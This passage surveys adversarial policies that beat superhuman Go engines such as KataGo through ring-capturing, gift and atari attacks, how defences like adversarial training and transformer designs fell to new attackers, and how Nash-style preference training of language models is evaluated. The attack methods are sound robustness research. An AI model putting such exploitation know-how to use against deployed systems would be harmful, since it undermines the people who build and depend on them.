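Wang and colleagues blocked the first attack with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The first adversary then lost every game. The patched version won 46% of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits, so the rule hardly affected KataGo's general strength.

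The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched engine. In an online discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave recalled that the team doubted the method would work and considered cancelling the run, but let it continue because some processors were idle. A few days later, the adversary's win rate suddenly rose. If the team had cancelled the run, the attack would have failed even though the engine was very exploitable.

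The new adversary's strategy changed during training. After about 220 million steps, it consistently beat the latest network playing without search, usually by capturing a large group that had nearly run out of liberties. This rarely worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, it mostly captured groups that formed a ring, and towards 500 million it began to beat KataGo with search as well.

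These are the results for the final version, which searched 600 positions per move:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The results against the original version matter because the patch creates a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass, but the patched engine cannot. Another adversary learned to exploit this weakness but lost to the original version, while the cyclic adversary beats both versions.

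The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 58% to 83%. Even at the low end, KataGo loses more often than it wins at a setting that takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The 97.3% win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability of about 0.47, and the 72% win rate gives 0.22.

In a January 2023 version of their work, Wang and colleagues reported a win rate of just over 77% against KataGo at superhuman settings. The win rate later rose with an adversary that had trained against more search.

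Training the final adversary took 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version used 7.6% and already won 94% of its games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits. The adversary needed less than 2% as many games as KataGo, but the later games took a lot of compute because KataGo searched so much in them.

#### How the adversary captures a ring

A cyclic group is a ring of connected stones, usually with some of the opponent's stones inside. The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its remaining liberties.

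In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began the small group on move 20 and the outer encirclement on move 74. More than 100 moves later, KataGo could still have saved its ring and won by a huge margin. The researchers think a player with only a few months' experience might have found the right move, but KataGo missed it. On move 189, the adversary made the ring's capture unavoidable.

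KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it. In some games it swings back and forth first. The adversary's own estimates change much more gradually.

Wu suggests a cause in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could learn to send running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group is a line or a branching tree, because each liberty enters the total once. In a ring, a total can travel back to where it started. If the ring has four liberties, a second lap could raise the count to eight, and a group that is close to capture would seem safe.

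A network could learn a method that handles rings, but Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games. Self-play therefore gave KataGo little reason to learn one. (KataGo's developers have since added such positions to its training.)

Some evidence supports this theory. Wu found that editing the position to break the ring eliminates KataGo's mistake, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, one with a complete ring and one without. A few of the network's internal signals differed sharply between the two, mainly in layer 26, though the error may begin earlier.

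Convolution is probably not the whole explanation. The project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that a Go engine built on a vision transformer, which does not use convolutions, is also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The lack of cyclic positions in self-play could affect both designs.

#### What search can and cannot fix

KataGo's win rate rises with more search, but this might only mean that it creates fewer rings. To test whether search also helps KataGo judge positions correctly, a Go expert on the team took ten games that it had lost to an earlier adversary and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight, so search does help it judge these positions.

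The adversary partly made up for this as it trained against more search. The decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture against KataGo at the lower setting and 8.4 moves before it at 10 million visits, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the capture. Even when the researchers gave KataGo one billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

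The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, but in five of those losses it made a mistake from a winning position. It was using the sampling search, which does not account for KataGo's own search. The recursive search found the right move in all five positions, needing only 10 simulated KataGo visits in two of them but 100,000 in another. Winning those five games would have raised the adversary's win rate from 82% to 92%.

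### Strength and the Elo estimate

No human has played enough games against KataGo at these settings to establish its rating directly. Wang and colleagues estimated it through a chain of comparisons that starts with the highest-rated human player. One link is ELF OpenGo, an older engine that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals:

| Player | Basis for the estimate | Elo rating |
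|---|---|---|
| Top human | Published rating | 3,845 |
| ELF OpenGo prototype, 80,000 visits | Assumed to be 400 points stronger | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo final version, 80,000 visits | 150 points stronger | 4,395 |
| Original KataGo, 80,000 visits | About equal to ELF OpenGo | 4,395 |
| Original KataGo, 1,600 visits | 834 points weaker with less search | 3,561 |
| Latest KataGo, no search | 823 points weaker, from 3,200 games | 2,738 |
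| Latest KataGo, 512 visits | 1,762 points stronger with more search | 4,500 |

The researchers conclude that KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional without search and more than 600 points above the best human at 512 visits. On the Go server KGS, a nearly identical network without search ranked among players in Europe's top 100, which separately supports the first estimate.

The first assumption in the chain, a 400-point lead, is uncertain because winning 20 games out of 20 is consistent with a true win rate as low as 83%, which corresponds to a lead of about 277 points. A lead that small would lower every later estimate by about 120 points, but KataGo at 512 visits would still be far above the top human.

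More seriously, the calculation assumes transitivity. It adds rating differences from games between engines and uses the total to predict results against people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, but their adversary violates it. Under the Elo formula, a player that beats KataGo at 4,096 visits 97.3% of the time should be rated about 620 points above it. Since KataGo is at least as strong at 4,096 visits as at 512, the adversary's rating should be above 5,100.

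The adversary plays like a beginner. In a month on KGS, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice grade. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games, and beat the pass-adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games listed on the web page *Human games*.

These results complete the cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. However, the adversary always modeled its opponent as KataGo, which is a poor model of the people it played. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

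The rating of 4,500 may still be a fair forecast for professionals who play normally, but people soon learned how to capture a ring.

### Transfer to other engines and to people

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman engines. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These win rates are too low to give a positive lower bound on exploitability, but the best human players almost never beat these engines, so any wins by a novice-level program suggest a shared weakness.

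Wu reports in *Go has been un-solved* that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third engine, MiniGo, all badly misjudge cyclic groups in test positions. The low win rates may therefore reflect the adversary's limitations more than the engines' resistance to the attack. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player suggests that the adversary learned which moves KataGo prefers and relies on them during the long build-up, even making mistakes that KataGo never punishes. Another engine may choose different moves and disrupt the trap without detecting it.

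People can adapt in ways that the adversary can't. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

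Pelrine even won games in which he gave the KGS program three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start. Wang and colleagues write that a professional with nine extra stones would have a virtually 100% chance of beating any opponent. A member of the team says in *Go has been un-solved* that someone outside the project has also beaten KataGo with a nine-stone handicap. Others have used the attack against the engines ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Fine Art.

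These games show that the exploit is a general strategy, not a memorised sequence of moves. They also show that an attacker may not need access to the target engine, since Pelrine learned from games against one engine and then defeated others. Attacks on an open system can therefore supply useful opponents for measuring the exploitability of a closed one.

### Are Go engines a special case?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable. The cyclic attack relies on long chains of stones, whose safety can depend on a distant part of the board. Engines had already struggled with long-range patterns such as ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the result depends on what lies at the far end. KataGo's developers had to add a hand-written ladder calculation to the network's inputs. Some readers of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have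 Surprising Failure Modes* concluded that the cyclic attack was a curiosity that developers would soon fix.

The researchers chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It is superhuman by a wide margin, and it learned by playing an opponent that was always trying to beat it. It also searches ahead before it moves, which gives it a chance to catch its network's mistakes. Many Go players had used it since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited either weakness.

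Some game theorists were unimpressed for another reason. One critic quoted in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* pointed out that textbooks already explain why simple self-play can produce exploitable strategies. The researchers replied that most machine-learning experts they had asked expected the attack to fail. Gleave later recalled that about half the people who commented on the project thought such a weakness was very unlikely, while the other half thought it was too obvious to need demonstrating.

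Neither group could predict from theory how hard the weakness would be to find or how much KataGo would lose because of it. The experiments measured both, but only for this engine and this method of attack. The robot experiments make it less likely that the problem is peculiar to Go, since those victims had different networks and a very different task. But the same attack mostly failed against the four-legged sumo wrestlers in those experiments, and it is unknown how often it would succeed in other games.

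## Defended Go engines tested by new attackers

KataGo's developers began training the engine against the cyclic attack in December 2022, and researchers later tried two other defences. Each defended engine won nearly all its games against older adversaries. Researchers then trained new adversaries against the defended engines. These often won, mostly with variants of the same attack.

A fixed test replays an old adversary against the defended engine, while an adaptive attack trains a new one against it. The two can give very different results. Suppose an engine loses 97% of its games to a known adversary and would lose 95% to an undiscovered one. If developers fix the first weakness, the known adversary's win rate falls from 97% to zero, but the engine's exploitability falls only from 0.47 to 0.45.

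### KataGo's patch

KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play training games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and left the other games unchanged to preserve its normal strength. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more such positions. According to a comment in *Go has been un-solved*, the network's predictions for many cyclic positions changed dramatically within two months.

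Wang and colleagues tested a network from May 2023, after five months of this training. The original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits per move, and only 119 of 2,050 when KataGo used no search.

They then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100-days against patched networks, about half as long as its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but the ring had moved from a corner of the board to the middle of one side, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website.

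The attacker's win rate of 47% gives no positive lower bound on exploitability. But KataGo lost these games through a mistake that amateurs avoid, which shows that the patch had not removed the weakness.

The adversary needed more computing time for each gain in win rate against the patched networks than against unpatched ones. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of the kind used in the patch might eventually make KataGo take too much computing time to exploit.

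### Three standards of robustness

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks and two defended engines of their own. They judged the engines by three standards.

An engine is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not rescue it from a losing mistake. The test assumes an observer who knows everything about the game and chooses when the person takes over from the engine. The engine fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. Without the observer, the person would have to predict the engine's mistakes or outplay it for the whole game. The word "intentionally" excludes habits that help only by luck. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can happen to stop a cyclic attack.

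Training-compute robustness is the least computing time needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the engine does. The training time of any successful attack is an upper bound. The engine's own training time is also an upper bound for a 50% win rate, because an attacker could repeat the training and get an equally strong player. This measure assumes that the attacker can't read the network's weights, because an attacker who could would copy the engine and win half the games without any training.

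Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly the engine's win rate against an adversary rises as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the engine improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the engine needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy, adding search is a poor way to fix that weakness.

### Training on hand-built positions

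By December 2023, KataGo had received 3.3 times as much training on cyclic positions as the network Wang and colleagues tested, and it no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against it.

One new adversary used a "gift attack", which doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but the adversary sets up the board so that doing so would repeat an earlier position, which Go's superko rule forbids. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network becomes superhuman.

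A KataGo developer, commenting online on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, suggests that the network misses the danger because similar shapes are fairly common in normal games. They are usually harmless there because the stones were played in a different order. The developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same under different versions of the superko rule. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects mistakes about rings.

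The other adversary continued the cyclic attack. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, so the network's exploitability is at least 0.25 at the first setting and 0.06 at the second. The new adversary's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

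### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A developer could try to prevent new attacks by repeatedly finding and fixing weaknesses before release. Tseng and colleagues tested this, starting from the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the engine against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved engine. The engine played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

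With moderate search, the engine quickly learned to beat each adversary, usually in more than 95% of games. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries, probably because the old games stayed in its training data. But after the ninth round of defence, the next adversary won 59% of games against the engine at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All the adversaries captured rings, but they varied the size and position of the ring, and especially the group inside it. These differences barely matter to a human player, and someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the others, whereas the engine had to learn them separately.

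The researchers also tested the engine against an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it discovered cyclic attacks, and trained it against only the final engine. It still learned a cyclic attack. This adversary leaves many of its stones in atari, where the engine could capture them on the next move. The engine could save its ring by making one of these captures, but it connects two parts of the ring instead and loses the whole group. The atari adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

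A third adversary, which passes on its first few moves, had similar results. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, gives its win rate as 91.5% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The defence also made the engine slightly weaker at normal Go. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network beat the final engine in 66% of games. This gives a lower bound of 0.16 on the defended engine's exploitability, which is tighter than the 0.09 from the ninth-round adversary at the same setting. However, the undefended network is an ordinary strong player, and only the adversary's wins reveal a mistake that people would avoid.

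### Changing the network's design

Earlier superhuman engines probably all used convolutional networks, and KataGo's creator had suggested that these networks were a cause of the cyclic weakness. An engine built on a vision transformer might avoid the weakness, because a vision transformer divides the board into small patches and lets information pass directly between distant ones.

Tseng and colleagues trained such an engine entirely through self-play. They estimate that it plays just below the best human at 32,768 visits and better than the best human at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other largely because of a difficult opening that had also troubled early versions of KataGo.

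The original cyclic adversary, which had never played this engine, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the engine, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The new version also beat a convolutional network that the researchers had trained for comparison, so it did not rely on a flaw specific to transformers.

The engine misjudged rings even on a small board. In one 11×11 position that was winning for Black, it put White's chance of winning at 79.9% with 512 visits. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7%, which was correct. With 2,048 visits, the engine also judged the original position correctly.

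Both the transformer and the comparison network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as training made them stronger. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design could fix it.

*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In a test using 24 games with circular patterns, the design reduced the existing cyclic adversary's success from 70.44% to 23.91%. This fixed test does not show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

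### The cost of attack and defence

The table gives each new adversary's computing time as a percentage of the engine's. The total includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The last column covers only the further training against the defended engine or, for the May and December 2023 cyclic attacks, against a series of KataGo networks.

| Defended engine | Old adversary's win rate | New attack | New adversary's win rate (visits) | Total compute | Further training only |
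|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% | Cyclic | 47% (4,096) | 13% | 4% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% | 5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% | 3% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | Large ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% | 0.7% |
| Nine-round engine | About 3% | Ninth-round adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% | 4% |
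| Nine-round engine | About 3% | Atari | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% | 4% |
| Nine-round engine | About 3% | Early passes | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 9% | 0.7% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% | 73% |

An attacker who already has an earlier adversary only needs to train it further. Against the May 2024 network, this took 293 V100-days, compared with about 41,500 for all of KataGo's training.

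The percentages are a poor way to compare defences because they depend on how long each engine trained. The transformer's figures are high because it trained for only 563 V100-days. The further training needed to beat it took 409 V100-days, less than half of the 1,098 used for the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network. The 467% total is also a very loose bound on the transformer's robustness, since training a second copy would have taken only 100% of the transformer's training compute and produced an opponent that wins half the time.

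Over the nine rounds, training the engine took 282 V100-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 V100-days and the attack took 1,195. Stopping a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute. The harder part is finding the attacks to train against, since any one that is missed may be enough for an attacker.

### How far the defences helped

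New attacks generally became harder to find, but not at every search setting. The atari adversary won more than 60% of games against the nine-round engine at 256 visits after about 500 V100-days, less training than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended network. At higher search settings the defended engine was much harder to beat, and the atari adversary stopped improving after about 1,400 V100-days.

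The atari adversary and the ninth-round adversary both trained only against engines using up to 512 visits. The atari adversary almost never won at 4,096 visits, but the ninth-round adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. A tester who had tried only the atari attack might have wrongly concluded that more search solved the problem.

How much training an attack needs also depends partly on luck. The attack on the May 2024 network took less additional training than the one on the December 2023 network, even though KataGo had trained on more cyclic positions by then. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December adversary had settled on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which may also mean that KataGo's training had left fewer attacks that worked.

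Kellin Pelrine, the researcher who had learned the original attack by hand, tried to copy the new ones. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the narrow cyclic attack. With the large-ring attack, he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third try. He could make the gift attack work when KataGo searched little, but not at 256 or 512 visits, because KataGo has to search enough to choose the gift but not enough to find what follows.

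Search therefore works well against the gift and atari attacks. The engines still needed more extra search to beat the strongest cyclic adversaries than to beat copies of themselves. None of the engines was human-robust, because an amateur could have saved the ring by capturing the group inside it.

### Why training on attacks did not generalise

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play explores too little, because an engine that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. The engine doesn't learn to defend rings if its opponent never tries to capture them.

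The nine-round engine played 18% of its training games against cyclic adversaries, so a lack of cyclic positions can't be the whole explanation. But each adversary repeated one or two versions of the attack, so those games had relatively little variety. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the KataGo developer lists several ways cyclic positions can differ, including the size of the ring, the number of liberties, and whether the group inside is alive. These features combine into an enormous number of cases, and an adversary gains little by exploring them once it finds one that works.

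Normal Go also has an enormous number of capturing races, and engines play them well because self-play covers enough of them. The developer thinks little of this knowledge carries over to rings. People can apply the same rule to every capturing race, including those that involve rings.

It is unclear whether more varied examples would be enough. If the network only needs wider coverage, a large collection of different attacks could teach it a general rule. If it learns each shape separately, developers would need examples of nearly every case. The nine-round experiment can't settle this because it produced only nine adversaries, all descended from the same one.

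### Untested remedies

If attacks took less computation to find, engines could be trained against more of them. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a program fails. It doesn't train an opponent, so it is much faster than the methods used against KataGo. A similar search might supply varied Go positions for training. Tseng and colleagues also suggest latent adversarial training, which disturbs the signals inside a network instead of finding a real game that causes the mistake.

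Other methods train against a population of opponents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), for example, keeps every strategy found so far, computes an equilibrium among them, and trains a best response to that equilibrium. It then adds this response to the population and repeats.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this can help. A player who always trains against the latest opponent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, without becoming less exploitable. PSRO also starts with rock and adds paper, then scissors. Once the population contains all three, the equilibrium mixes them equally, and no new strategy can beat that mixture.

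In Go, the best responses would be approximate, and each could take hundreds of V100-days to train. If training misses a weakness, the population will lack the opponent needed to fix it. Wang and colleagues expect population methods to be more robust than self-play but to need more compute.

Regularised equilibrium methods change the payoffs instead. DeepNash, a program for the hidden-information board game Stratego, penalises each player for departing from a reference policy. It approaches the equilibrium of this penalised game, uses the result as the new reference policy, and repeats. Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times the size of Go's, so Go's size alone does not rule out the approach. But DeepNash's strong results in Stratego do not show that the approach would remove the cyclic weakness from a Go engine.

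A developer could also keep updating the engine while attackers train against it. This would not make any single version less exploitable, but attackers could no longer practise indefinitely against a frozen copy. Updates would not protect an engine that people can download and run themselves. Tseng and colleagues did not test any of these remedies.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. Its training website reports more than 95 million training games and lists a strong new network added in April 2026. KataGo's ratings come from about two million games between its own networks. The developers use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but they warn that the ratings may still be slightly inflated because KataGo plays only itself. The rating games do not include opponents trained to exploit it.

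*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Shin had a two-stone handicap and apparently did not use a cyclic attack. The result does not bound KataGo's exploitability in even games.

KataGo also released transformer-based networks in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says the networks give significantly stronger analysis at almost the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. There appears to be no published test of these networks against cyclic attacks, and no trained attack on KataGo newer than those of Tseng and colleagues. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer engine was vulnerable, so the new design alone is not evidence that KataGo's weakness is gone.

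## What preference-training studies prove and what they measure

Ordinary self-play left Go engines with weaknesses that outsiders had to find. Several methods for training language models aim instead for the equilibrium of the preference game, where exploitability is zero. Their developers have proved that idealised versions of these methods approach an equilibrium, but the proofs do not cover the language models trained in practice. In six papers on these methods from 2024 to 2026, the largest game with a reported duality gap has 100 possible answers. For language models, the papers report benchmark scores or win rates against particular opponents.

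### Nash learning from human feedback

In Nash learning from human feedback, Munos and colleagues replace the usual reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers to a prompt and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

A preference model may be more accurate on answers like those of the reference policy μ, so the researchers penalise policies for moving away from it. The payoff to π against π′ becomes

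P_β(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π, μ) + β KL(π′, μ).

Each player gains whatever penalty the other pays, so the game is still constant-sum. Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one equilibrium.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, which improves a policy in steps whose size it limits with the KL divergence. With step size η, each round has three parts:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy. The mixture gives answer y a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ηβ) · μ(y)^(ηβ).
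2. Find the win rate of every possible answer against this mixture.
3. Multiply the mixture's probability for each answer by exp(η × win rate), then rescale the results to add up to 1.

The answers A, B and C from the earlier worked example can illustrate one round. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, β is 0.1 and η is 5 (a large step, so that the change is visible):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
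| Current policy | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Mixture with the reference policy | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Answer's win rate against the mixture | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| New policy | 0.560 | 0.193 | 0.247 |

This round reduces the duality gap, measured without the penalty, from 0.067 to 0.035.

The convergence theorem concerns the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium π*_β to the current policy. In each round,

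KL(π*_β, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π*_β, πₜ) + 2η².

With a fixed step size, the bound levels off at 2η/β. If the step size shrinks on a particular schedule, the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)).

This is not yet a bound on the duality gap. Zhou and colleagues could not derive one from the theorem, because it limits the KL divergence in only one direction and their argument needs both. There is a cruder route to the gap without the penalty. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is d, the two policies' win rates against any opponent differ by at most √(d/2). Therefore

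gap(π_T) ≤ gap(π*_β) + √(2d).

In their language-model experiments, Munos and colleagues used a β of 0.008 and 10,000 training steps. Even if every step had been exact and followed the schedule, the theorem would allow a divergence of up to 12.5. The second term would then be 5, although a duality gap cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 25 million exact steps.

### The original game and the penalised game

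The bound includes its first term, gap(π*_β), because the penalised equilibrium can lose to an opponent that ignores the penalty. In the example with A, B and C, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, this equilibrium is about (0.427, 0.267, 0.306). Always answering A beats it 52.3% of the time, so its original gap is about 0.046.

A smaller penalty β brings the two equilibria closer together, but halving β quadruples the number of rounds that Nash-MD's bound requires.

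Which gap to report depends on which opponents matter. The penalised gap measures whether training has solved the problem the developers set. It is a poor guide to how the trained policy would do against a rival that is free to move far from the reference policy, and a user comparing two companies' models does not subtract a penalty from either.

### How the later methods differ

Most of the later methods use a version of the same update:

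log πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − ηβ) log πₜ(y) + ηβ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ opponent) + constant.

In Nash-MD, the opponent is the mixture. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the current policy as the opponent, so the model plays against its own latest version. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) does the same without the penalty. EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, first calculates a provisional new policy, then goes back and repeats the update with the provisional policy as the opponent.

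*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) solves a series of penalised games and updates the reference policy after each one, as DeepNash does in Stratego. Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) is closely related. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO; Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses several opponents at once, usually earlier versions of the model. ENPO (Nan and colleagues) makes the learner also sample answers that its current policy rarely gives.

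Some of the theorems apply to the final policy and others only to the average of all the policies from training. The two can have very different duality gaps. In the A, B and C game, a player who always switches to the best response cycles through all three answers. Each answer has a gap of 0.2 or 0.4, but their average, the uniform mixture, has a gap of 0.067.

To use an average policy, a developer would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each answer. Averaging the versions' weights takes less storage but produces a different policy. Munos and colleagues tried a running average of the weights, and the resulting models lost to the best Nash-MD models.

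The table summarises the guarantees, where T is the number of rounds:

| Method | Policy covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Final | KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium falls as 1/T |
| SPPO | Average | Original gap falls roughly as 1/√T |
| INPO | Average | Penalised gap falls as 1/√T |
| INPO | Final | KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium falls as 1/T |
| MPO | Final | KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium falls exponentially; original gap eventually reaches zero |
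| EGPO | Final | Penalised gap falls exponentially; original gap falls roughly as 1/T if β suits the target |
| COMAL | Final | Policy eventually reaches an equilibrium of the original game |
| MNPO | Average | Multiplayer gap falls as 1/√T if all players share one judge |
| ENPO | Average or best | Total regret, which is tied to the penalised gap, grows more slowly than T |

Wu and colleagues define MNPO's gap on a different scale, as what one player could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. With two players, this is half the duality gap, just as exploitability in poker is half of NashConv.

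ENPO's guarantee applies to the best policy, which is the version with the smallest duality gap. The algorithm can return that version only if someone first measures the gap of every version.

### What the six papers measured

The next table lists the main results for language models and the duality gaps in the body of each paper. For EGPO, it also includes the games with 100 answers, which appear only in an appendix. In the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks, a judge compares a model's answers with those of one fixed opponent, a version of GPT-4.

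| Paper | Duality gap | Language model | Results for the new method | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues (Nash-MD) | None | T5X-L | Best version won 53–98% against each of 13 other policies | PaLM 2 Large |
| Zhang and colleagues (INPO) | None | Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2: 42.6% (SPPO 32.8%); Arena-Hard: 37.8% (SPPO 29.2%) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Zhou and colleagues (EGPO) | Penalised, with 10 or 100 answers | Gemma-2-2B | Won up to 77% against the reference policy and 51–74% against other methods | Same as in training |
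| Wu and colleagues (MNPO) | None | Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval 2: 57.3% (INPO 56.1%); Arena-Hard: 52.3% (INPO 48.0%) | GPT-5-mini |
| Liu and colleagues (COMAL) | Original, with 3 answers | Llama-3-8B | Won 60–90% against the starting model and other methods | Same as in training |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | Won 57–91% against the starting model and other methods | Same as in training |
| Nan and colleagues (ENPO) | None | Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2: 58.3% (INPO 53.7%); Arena-Hard: 55.1% (INPO 50.8%) | GPT-4o-mini |

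None of the six papers reports a gap for a language model. Only the EGPO and COMAL papers report gaps for toy games, and both use head-to-head results for language models. Of the other four, three rely on benchmarks instead of a tournament between the trained models.

Liu and colleagues tested SPPO, INPO and COMAL on a game with three answers in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. SPPO cycled and moved away from the equilibrium. INPO converged to the equilibrium of the penalised game, so its gap in the original game stopped shrinking. COMAL's gap fell to around 10⁻¹¹.

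Zhou and colleagues filled preference tables with random win rates and measured the penalised gap. With ten answers and exact updates, EGPO's gap fell exponentially, as their theorem predicts, while Nash-MD's levelled off at a higher value. They also tested a small neural network that chose among 100 answers. This test comes closer than any other in the papers to measuring the gap of a trained language model, but the network's input was random noise instead of prompts.

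Nan and colleagues also came close to measuring exploitability. The practical version of ENPO updates an adversary alongside the policy to find informative answers. That adversary's win rate against the finished model would have been a lower bound on exploitability, but their main results do not include it.

### What the reported results imply about the gap

Some of these results imply a lower bound on the duality gap. INPO scored 37.8% on Arena-Hard, so the GPT-4 opponent won about 62% of comparisons. The original gap is therefore at least about 0.24 on those prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Scores above 50%, like those of MNPO and ENPO, give no positive bound.

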